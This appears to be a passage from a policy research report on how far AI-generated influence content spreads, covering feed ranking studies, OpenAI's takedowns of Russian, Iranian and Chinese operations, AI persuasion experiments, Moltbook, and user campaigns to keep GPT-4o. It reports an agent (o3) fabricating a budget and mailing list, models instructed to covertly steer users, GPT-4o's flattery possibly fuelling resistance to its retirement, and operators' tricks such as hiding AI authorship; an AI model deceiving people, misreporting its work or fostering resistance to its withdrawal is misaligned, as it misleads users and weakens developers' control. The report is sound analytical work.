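Researchers have several ways to score an account's position in a network. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* describes PageRank, which counts an account's connections and gives more weight to those from important accounts. Another method, k-core decomposition, finds the accounts at the centre of a network but can't distinguish between them. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues added up the connections of each person's contacts, and found that the median supersharer ranked above 86% of the voters in the study.

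All these methods need a particular account in a particular network, and a language model usually has neither. Its output can go out through thousands of accounts that have nothing else in common, and a single network score would have to average over all of them.

A chat assistant is connected to all its users, so it would look like an enormous hub, but this adds no information beyond the user count. The users' own positions in the network might matter, but the provider could estimate them only by finding out who the users are and what they pass on, which would raise privacy concerns.

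Some AI systems have their own position in a social network. Grok replies publicly on X under its own account, so researchers could score that account like any other. They could do the same for an agent with permission to post from a company's accounts. In these cases, the score would describe one deployment and wouldn't apply to the same model elsewhere.

For most influence campaigns, it is better to assess all of an operator's accounts together. Scoring them one at a time could miss a swarm of accounts that might each have few followers but together surround the same community. An assessor would need to know how many different people the accounts reached and how many of those people heard from several of them. Follower counts alone would miss people reached through retweets, which by election day in 2016 accounted for between 75% and 80% of exposures to foreign influence accounts and came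 mostly from ordinary users.

Even a good score wouldn't directly measure risk. Central accounts mattered a great deal in the model of public consensus, but targeting hubs reduced the damage in one simulation of low-quality content and slightly increased it in another. A regulator could reasonably use network position to decide which campaigns to investigate first, but would have less basis for using it to move an AI model up a tier.

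Access to data would also be a problem, because neither platforms nor model providers could score an operator's network reliably without information from the other. Platforms can see how accounts are connected but often can't tell which model wrote a post, while model providers can see what their systems write but usually not where it ends up.

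## How far does AI-made content travel, and what part does platform ranking play?

Many of the AI-assisted influence campaigns that OpenAI has exposed drew tiny audiences on social media, and those that reached more people mostly did so by getting into real news outlets. Platform ranking strongly affects how many people see a social media post, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### How a ranked feed works

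A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. To build a ranked feed, the platform first collects recent posts from those accounts and some from accounts the user doesn't follow. A machine-learning model then predicts how the user would react to each post. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Finally, the platform combines the predictions for each post into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

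Suppose a platform ranks posts by expected points, giving 1 point for a like and 20 for a reply. A user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The same user has a 4% chance of liking a stranger's rude post about immigration, but a 3% chance of replying to complain about it. That post scores 0.04 + 0.6 = 0.64 and appears above the photo.

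An account's follower count is a poor guide to how many people see a given post. Some followers won't open the app that day, others won't scroll far enough to see the post, and the platform may show it to people who don't follow the account. OpenAI (2025) described a covert operation whose AI newsreader had a TikTok channel with about 1,900 followers. Views of the channel's videos ranged from 87 to 63,300.

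Very large differences in followers still matter. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operator who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the tweets. But the larger account had about 725 times the followers and got about 2,600 times the views, so even here views weren't proportional to followers.

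### What ranking amplifies

Amplification is the extra exposure a platform's ranking gives to content, compared with a baseline such as a chronological feed. Some of the best measurements come from inside Twitter. When the company introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users who had ranked feeds. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on a user's screen for half a second. Amplification of 0% means both groups were equally likely to see a set of tweets, and 100% means people with ranked feeds were twice as likely to see it.

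The study covered 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In Britain, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Canada, it was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The main right-wing party was amplified significantly more than its left-wing rival in every country except Germany. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones, contrary to what many people expected.

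Amplification for individual politicians ranged from below 0% to 400%, where 400% means five times the chronological reach, and had no detectable relationship with their party. A party's amplification can differ from its members' because their audiences overlap. Suppose two members of a party reach 100 different people each through chronological feeds, and 200 each through ranked feeds. If both ranked audiences are the same 200 people, the party reaches 200 people through either type of feed, so its amplification is 0%. If the ranked audiences are separate, the party reaches 400 people through ranked feeds and its amplification is 100%. Each politician's own amplification is 100% in both cases.

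Huszár and colleagues probably underestimated the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts that others had discovered through ranked feeds and shared. They also didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

Milli and colleagues studied which kinds of posts ranking favours. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD), stronger partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). They also made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17 SD).

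Users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected, which weakens the defence that ranking gives people what they want. When Milli and colleagues reordered the collected tweets by how much users said they valued them, the top tweets were less angry and less hostile, but they may also have agreed more with what users already believed. Users rated each tweet right after reading it, so the ratings don't show a lasting change in anyone's feelings.

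Neither study separated AI-written posts from human ones. A system that ranks by predicted engagement would probably favour AI text only if that text were better at provoking engagement. An operator can ask a model for the kind of angry post that does well, but people were already writing many of those.

### When ranking changes minds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Guess and colleagues ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They moved some Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds. The political content in these users' feeds changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

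Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning ranking on might have effects that turning it off doesn't undo. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested switches in both directions. The researchers worked without X's cooperation and used a browser extension to record the posts some participants would see under each setting.

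| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions about policy and current news shifted by 0.12 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. Party identification and hostility between the parties didn't change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one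 had no significant effect on any of these measures.

The likely explanation is that ranking changed whom people followed. Users who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, and would still see their posts if they later turned ranking off. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The Meta experiment may have found no effect because its users had already followed the accounts that ranking had shown them.

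This explanation is uncertain because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who keep the default. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they couldn't rule out unmeasured differences. The shift seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents.

The 0.12 SD shift is more than three times the effect of the assistant that covertly argued about universal basic income for eight weeks. The two experiments measured different opinions, so the comparison is rough. But exposure probably explains some of the gap, since about half the posts in the X feeds were political, while the assistant rarely mentioned basic income.

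In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues changed where one kind of political post appeared in X users' feeds. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of 35 posts before it appeared. Software identified political posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then moved them up the feed for some users and down for others. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

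X's own ranking didn't have this effect on hostility between the parties, perhaps because it changes many things about a feed at once, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. Their result also means that a platform's ranking system, which is an AI system with an enormous audience, can change attitudes just by reordering posts that people have already written.

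### Rating how far a campaign spreads

Investigators can rarely run an experiment on a covert campaign they discover. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed rating campaigns by where their content spreads, which investigators can observe as soon as someone posts it. The scale has six categories. OpenAI uses it to rate the operations it finds, and the right-hand column shows the categories it gave some of its 2026 cases.

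| Category | How far the campaign spreads | OpenAI cases from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese posts criticising US tariffs and technology policy |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Iranian social media comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Posts linked to the Russian network Rybar; a fake think tank |
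| 4 | Mainstream news outlets amplify it | Iranian articles under fake names; articles planted in Argentina and in African countries |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | A Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI put the operation in Category 3 because it found no mainstream outlets amplifying the content. The Argentine operation, which defended an alleged cult leader, reached Category 4 because some regional news sites published its articles, even though its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten likes, comments or shares.

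The ratings also depend on what investigators believe at the time. In October 2024, OpenAI put the operation with the AI newsreader in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Later research found that these were probably fictional.

Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale doesn't require investigators to measure changes in the audience's behaviour. That makes it practical, but a campaign could reach Category 5 without persuading anyone, for instance if a politician repeats a claim to condemn it. The scale can also miss campaigns that aren't designed to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites a service Anthropic uncovered in 2025 that used fake personas to promote clients' political narratives. Anthropic called for new ways to assess operations that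 build relationships and join communities. A coordinated group of AI accounts might do this for months and stay in a low category.

### The Russian and Iranian operations

OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind two operations, which its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Dark Clark was Russian and mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a fake research centre, hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of the operation's stories became prominent enough for fact-checkers to examine them and for officials to deny them.

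OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, its first use of that rating, because of an incident in Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

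The Russian and Iranian influence operations whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI banned are weak evidence that AI-written content travels far. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign content. A trick used in Peru relied on a fake email that appeared to come from a trusted authority, which doesn't require AI. The operators sometimes claimed to have caused events in which they played no part, so their reports aren't a reliable measure of their influence.

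The Iranian operation relied more on AI. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors under seven fake names. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

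The contrast is useful because the same operators used one company's models for both tasks. The articles had the advantage of appearing in publications that already had readers. One publication had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, although this doesn't show how many people read the articles. AI may still have been important in getting the articles published. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped the operators write authentically enough for legitimate outlets, which a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years ago.

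### Other cases

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a similar contrast in Africa. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles that appeared on African news sites, many under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly an academic with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he existed. The operation did worse on Facebook, where one of its pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none.

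In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake Israeli think tank called the International Burke Institute, which published an index that praised Russia's "sovereignty". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute's website listed at least three current or former Council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Typical posts got few views, though related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank*.

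OpenAI found little authentic engagement with two Chinese campaigns that it describes in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In one, accounts posing as Americans complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. The other attacked US tariffs.

None of the first five operations that OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Later operations were rated Category 4 and 5, but the highest-rated cases relied on planted articles, fake institutions and impersonation, which all predate chatbots, so the ratings are not clear evidence that AI is helping campaigns spread further. OpenAI said that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Across the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that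 got content into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

These 30 operations aren't a representative sample. OpenAI can only find campaigns that use its models, and it may be more likely to catch careless operators. A campaign that ran a downloaded model on its own computers could have a much larger audience and never appear in the company's reports.

### Who could count the audience?

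Indirect reach depends on the model, the operator and the platform. The same model wrote the six tweets from a single prompt on the same occasion, but one got over 2,600 times as many views as another because of the account that posted it and the exposure it got on X. If a developer's risk tier depended on those views, the tier could change because an operator bought a popular account or a platform adjusted its ranking.

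The developer may not know that the audience exists. OpenAI found the tweets by searching for exact matches to text ChatGPT had generated, but couldn't confirm how the text reached the accounts that posted it. Light editing can make such matches harder to find. In the Argentine and African operations, some published articles were missing the long dashes in ChatGPT's version, probably because the operators wanted to hide that AI had written them. Exact matching also works only for a company that has kept its model's output, so it can't show how much of a whole feed is AI-made.

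Some operators use several models, and some go ahead even when one refuses to help. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user's later reports suggested that the campaign had taken place anyway, without ChatGPT. They also described thousands of fake accounts and the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones. A developer whose model runs on someone else's computer normally can't see what it writes or who reads it.

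Developers still have some responsibility, since they can refuse requests, look for misuse and ban accounts. But these measures make sense whether a campaign reaches 50 people or 5 million, and developers can't wait to find out how many people it reaches before acting.

Platforms could report how many people see AI-made content. Twitter could already count how many different users in a country had seen a set of tweets, and X displays view counts that outsiders can check. If OpenAI gave X a list of accounts that had posted text from a covert campaign, X could work out how many people had seen their posts and how many of those people didn't follow the accounts. The largest platforms also have their own risk duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, so asking them for these figures would not be an entirely new kind of burden.

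This would work well for campaigns that someone has already discovered, but it would miss the rest. Each platform could also count only its own users, which would leave out people who read a planted article on a news site. To estimate how much of the exposure came from ranking, a platform would also need a comparison group like Twitter's 1%. Platforms have a commercial reason not to keep one, since people in the X experiment used the platform more when they switched to the ranked feed. The figures would arrive after people had seen the posts, so they would be more useful for investigating a campaign than for choosing a model's tier before release.

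A tier based on audience size would suit a platform's ranking system better than a language model whose text happens to end up in the feed. The platform knows how many people use its feed, controls what the ranking favours, and can test a change on a random group of users before everyone gets it.

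## Can AI get people, or other AI agents, to act together?

A short conversation with an AI can make people noticeably more likely to sign a petition, especially if they already support the cause. There is much less evidence that AI can get a crowd to act together, and in the best-known cases people did much of the organising.

### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did, whereas most persuasion experiments measure what people say they believe. Its two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, included 14,779 UK adults. Some took part in both, which gave 17,950 responses.

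The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, run by groups such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Liberty and Save the Children. A leading AI model, instructed not to reveal its aim, then tried to persuade the participant to sign. The chats averaged about five turns and seven minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page, enter a name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click a button.

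In the first experiment, the persuasive chat made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. In the second, which used some newer models and different prompts, it made them 19.7 points more likely to sign. The effect on donations was smaller. People in the first experiment gave the organisation about 8p more from their bonus, and people in the second were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25p donation to it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with expert persuaders, AI also did better than professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm when they competed for real charitable donations.

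The prompts that most increased support for a petition weren't the ones that got the most signatures. In the first petition experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight strategies. Neither differs significantly from zero, but with so few data points a real correlation could easily go undetected. For the eight strategies, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8.

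The results for factual prompts are better evidence that the two effects differ. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was one of the best ways to raise support for a petition, as in earlier experiments. But it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Letting the model choose from all the techniques worked best, raising it by 23.7. Even the worst strategy worked fairly well, so having the conversation mattered more than the technique.

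Opinions shifted mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who had. This analysis was exploratory, but the result is plausible, since someone who already agrees may only need a reminder and a link. Hackenburg and colleagues checked that the pattern didn't simply reflect supporters having little room to move up the opinion scale.

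A test of attitude change could therefore give a low score to a chatbot that changes nobody's mind but gets thousands of sympathisers to act. Audience size can also mislead, because a system with a larger audience may mobilise fewer people. Suppose one chatbot talks to 10,000 sympathisers and raises the share who act by 20 percentage points, while another talks to 100,000 indifferent people and raises it by 1 point. The first gets 2,000 more people to act and the second 1,000.

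The earlier election example left out the 500,000 users who already supported the favoured candidate, because the assistant had little chance of persuading them. If the assistant instead raised their turnout by 1 percentage point, the margin would shift by 5,000 votes in the candidate's favour, half as much as it did through persuasion.

These experiments probably overstate what would happen outside a study. The researchers paid people to have the conversation, and signing a petition is quick and free. Facebook's message showing friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, about a fiftieth of the larger effect on signing. But voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and nobody paid Facebook's users to look at the message.

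### Thresholds, common knowledge and timing

Signatures add up whether or not the signers know about each other, but each worker's decision to strike depends on what they expect others to do. A worker who walks out alone may lose their job, but probably won't if the whole workforce walks out too. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described such decisions in terms of a person's threshold, which is the number of others who have to act before that person will.

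Suppose 100 employees are considering a walkout. One will leave even if nobody else does. Two will leave once two others have gone, one needs three others, one needs four, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first employee leaves and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to go. Suppose instead that a chatbot persuades one of the two people who need two others to leave early. Two people have then left, so the other one follows. That makes three, which is enough for the next person, and eventually all 100 have left.

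An opinion survey would show almost no difference between the workforce where one person walked out and the workforce where everyone did. Likewise, if the person who needed 30 others had needed 31, the walkout would have stopped at 30 people. Nobody knows the thresholds in a real workforce this precisely, so even a developer with excellent persuasion data couldn't predict which extra participant would matter.

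People also need to know about each other's intentions. If 60 employees would each leave as long as the other 59 did, they might all stay because none of them knows this. Telling each one privately may not help, since each would still wonder whether the others had heard. They need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public announcement can create common knowledge, but a private chat usually can't. An assistant used by all 60 could create it by asking each of them whether they would join if the others did, then announcing to everyone at once that enough people had agreed.

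The announcement would also need to set a date, since timing matters here, as in the earlier example of bank customers withdrawing their savings.

### Tipping points in groups

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a committed minority has to be to change what a group does. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, paired members tried to give the same name to a picture of a face and earned money if they matched. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the researchers began insisting on a different one. Minorities smaller than about 25% of the group failed to change the convention, while larger ones succeeded, and in one case the difference between failure and success was a single person.

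The 25% figure isn't special, and the researchers expected the tipping point to vary between settings. Players in the game lost almost nothing by changing the name they gave a face, and they all wanted to agree. People deciding whether to strike have more to lose, and some of them may want the strike to fail.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a similar game with groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. The agents still settled on shared names without anyone directing them, and committed minorities could overturn those names. The size of the minority needed varied widely with the model and the name being replaced.

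Groups could also develop a preference for one name even when single agents showed none. This is a problem for safety tests that examine one agent at a time. But agreeing on a name is a very simple kind of coordination, and the researchers rewarded the agents for matching. It is much harder for agents to divide up work, keep to a schedule and recruit people.

### An event organised by agents

AI Digest's AI Village project gave several agents that harder task. Each agent had a computer and internet access, and they shared a group chat that visitors could join. Four agents set out to write an interactive story and hold an in-person celebration of it with 100 people. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park on 18 June 2025.

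The agents wrote the story, made the slides and a sign-up form, and advertised the event on Twitter. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a host by tweeting a request for one. But over 26 days, the agents sent only eight emails to venues. OpenAI's o3 made up a budget and a mailing list of 93 people, and the agents spent four days looking for the list even after people had told them it didn't exist. AI Digest's staff eventually told them to give up on venues and pick a park, and provided someone to livestream the event.

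In *PRIMARY HOPE*, the host, Schiavo, says she volunteered mostly out of curiosity. She knew most of the people who came, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, and others were interested in AI safety. One attendee said they had flown in from Texas.

The agents did much of the organising here, with help from staff and volunteers when they got stuck. But the event is weak evidence that agents can draw a crowd for a cause, because people seem to have come mainly because AI had organised it. Newer models would probably manage the emails and forms much better. They would still need an audience, and these agents had only a small Twitter following and no real mailing list.

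### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and seemed to show coordination on a much larger scale. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. They discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and posted manifestos against humanity. Some observers thought the agents were organising themselves.

The security company Wiz soon found an exposed database that suggested otherwise. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site also couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as agents.

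Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how much of the activity was autonomous. Software woke many of the agents at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, while a person prompting it would make its timing erratic. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced.

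By this measure, 15.3% of accounts with at least five posts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Only 9,838 of the nearly 56,000 agents in the data had posted that often. Four accounts produced about 32% of all comments in the first part of the study, almost all of them on one day. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that the four accounts were a coordinated bot farm, probably with human operators.

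The timing method has some problems. Li tested it using a 44-hour shutdown, after which all agents needed new login details. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li explains this by suggesting that human operators returned first. But Li also found an unusually large share of regular posters over the next few days and suggests that autonomous agents could resume without human help, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation.

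Li also found that none of six viral episodes, including the religion and the manifestos, clearly began with an autonomous agent. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the accounts that started them. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four picked at random would include none about half the time.

Other research gives better reasons to doubt that the agents were organising. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the agents hardly ever argued or responded to each other in turn, and that their stated identities rarely predicted their behaviour. Firm changes to their instructions altered their behaviour overnight, while gentler guidance had little effect. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners wrote files that set each agent's beliefs, personality, topics and posting rules.

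*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) found that activity from about 185,000 agents had many of the statistical patterns of human communities. For example, most of the activity and attention was concentrated in a few agents and posts. But a crowd can produce such patterns without any shared goal, so they aren't evidence of joint action.

People therefore did much of the organising on Moltbook, by writing agents' instructions, prompting them or running many accounts. Large groups of agents could still do harm. If one instruction can change what thousands of agents do overnight, whoever controls it can coordinate them without the agents having to agree on anything.

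### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o model acted together to campaign for keeping it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available to all paying users (Willison, 2025).

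Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from only 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were more likely to mention users' rights. Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest, but comparing posts can't establish causation.

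OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users organised on a subreddit and planned street protests at OpenAI's headquarters. In the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners described themselves as a "global coalition" of users and developers. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 11% of the posts clear enough to analyse were mainly about collective action, such as sharing petitions. Posting peaked around the February retirement.

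This time OpenAI went ahead, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had the warmth and creative support people had asked for (OpenAI, 2026). In October, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported that supporters were still campaigning (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). One had proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it elsewhere.

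The first protest succeeded and the second failed, even though people posted more the second time. A few hundred accounts can apparently be enough if the company loses little by giving way. OpenAI also made it easier for its critics to coordinate. In August it took the model away from most users at the same moment, which gave them a shared grievance. In January it announced a fixed date for the removal, so they also had a common deadline.

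Users did the organising, and there is no good evidence that GPT-4o planned any of it. The model still contributed, because its behaviour made people attached to it. It also tended to agree with its users, so it may have encouraged those who wanted to campaign and helped them write their posts, but how often is unknown.

A model that people love may stay online longer, even if it has no goal of surviving. This could be a safety problem if a company needed to withdraw a popular model quickly because it was dangerous. The number of users would be a poor guide to how much resistance the company would face, since a small, devoted group might protest harder than a large, casual one.

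### Can developers test for this before release?

Developers could test whether a model gets individuals to act. The petition experiments are a reasonable template, because they used random assignment and recorded real actions. But such a test might not distinguish models well. The models in those experiments had broadly similar effects, and a test with 1,000 people per model could reliably detect only differences of about 6 percentage points or more.

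Coordination is harder to test because researchers have to compare groups instead of individuals. Suppose 50% of groups reach the number they need to act without an AI's help, and 70% with it. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 90 groups in each condition, or around 4,500 people in total if each group has 25. A large company could afford this. The harder problem is that volunteers in a game don't risk their jobs or arrest, so their thresholds for joining in may have little to do with those of real protesters. Researchers also can't start a real bank run to test a model's ability to cause one.

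Simulated groups of agents would be cheaper, and they suit products that run many agents together. But Moltbook suggests that the results could change with the instructions owners give their agents, which a developer won't know before release.

It would be easier to check what the finished product lets an assistant do. Before launch, a developer can find out whether the assistant can contact many users about the same action, see how many have agreed, and tell them all when to start. The developer couldn't tell from these functions how many people would respond, but an assistant without them would find it much harder to coordinate its users.

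### The same capacity serves lawful protest

All the petitions in the experiments belonged to real, lawful campaigns. If a high mobilisation score moved a model up a risk tier, stricter rules would apply to the models most useful to charities, unions and residents' associations. A developer could lower a model's score by making it refuse to help anyone organise.

The people who set or apply the tiers may be the ones others want to protest against. One of the petitions, run by Liberty, opposed facial recognition, and a government that wants to use that technology has a reason to prefer weaker organising tools. So does a company whose users are campaigning to bring back an old model. China already uses social mobilisation as a legal test for some online services, so the concern isn't just hypothetical.

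These are good reasons not to treat the ability to mobilise people as a danger in itself, but they are weaker arguments against rules on deception. A union that asks a chatbot to draft a strike leaflet has chosen its own cause, and its members can see who is asking them to act. Users have less chance to object when an assistant steers them into a campaign while hiding that aim, as the models in the petition experiments did under instruction.

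Lies about how many people have joined deserve particular attention because a false count can meet a person's threshold for joining. In the walkout example, instead of persuading someone to leave early, the chatbot could have told the staff that two people were outside when there was only one. All 100 would still have left.

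## Which laws and company policies already tie AI duties to reach?

The EU, China and California all have rules that apply to an AI service once it has enough users. The thresholds range from 100,000 monthly users for companion chatbots in China to 45 million for search engines in the EU. Most of these rules cover services such as ChatGPT rather than the models they run on. Governments and companies sort models into risk tiers mainly by capability or by the amount of computation used to train them.

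### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has a tier for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many tasks, and developers can build them into many products. Companies that provide models in this tier must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

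Models enter the tier mainly through a computation threshold. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, though the developer can contest this. When negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023, experts thought that only OpenAI's GPT-4 would automatically meet it (Fortune, 2023). Developers have since trained dozens of models above the threshold.

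The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for this decision. Five describe the model itself, including its size, training data and benchmark results. The other two are about reach: whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, and how many registered end users it has.

The Commission must presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission must still make an overall assessment. By contrast, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in the tier unless its developer objects successfully. The annex sets no such threshold for end users, though the Commission could add one by amending the annex, without a new law.

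The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, also uses the figure of 10,000 business users to help identify "gatekeepers", the companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The figure is a decent indicator of commercial importance but a poor one of influence over the public. Ten thousand firms might use a model to sort invoices, while the developer of a companion app with 5 million users might count as a single business user of the model behind it.

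### Reach without frontier capabilities

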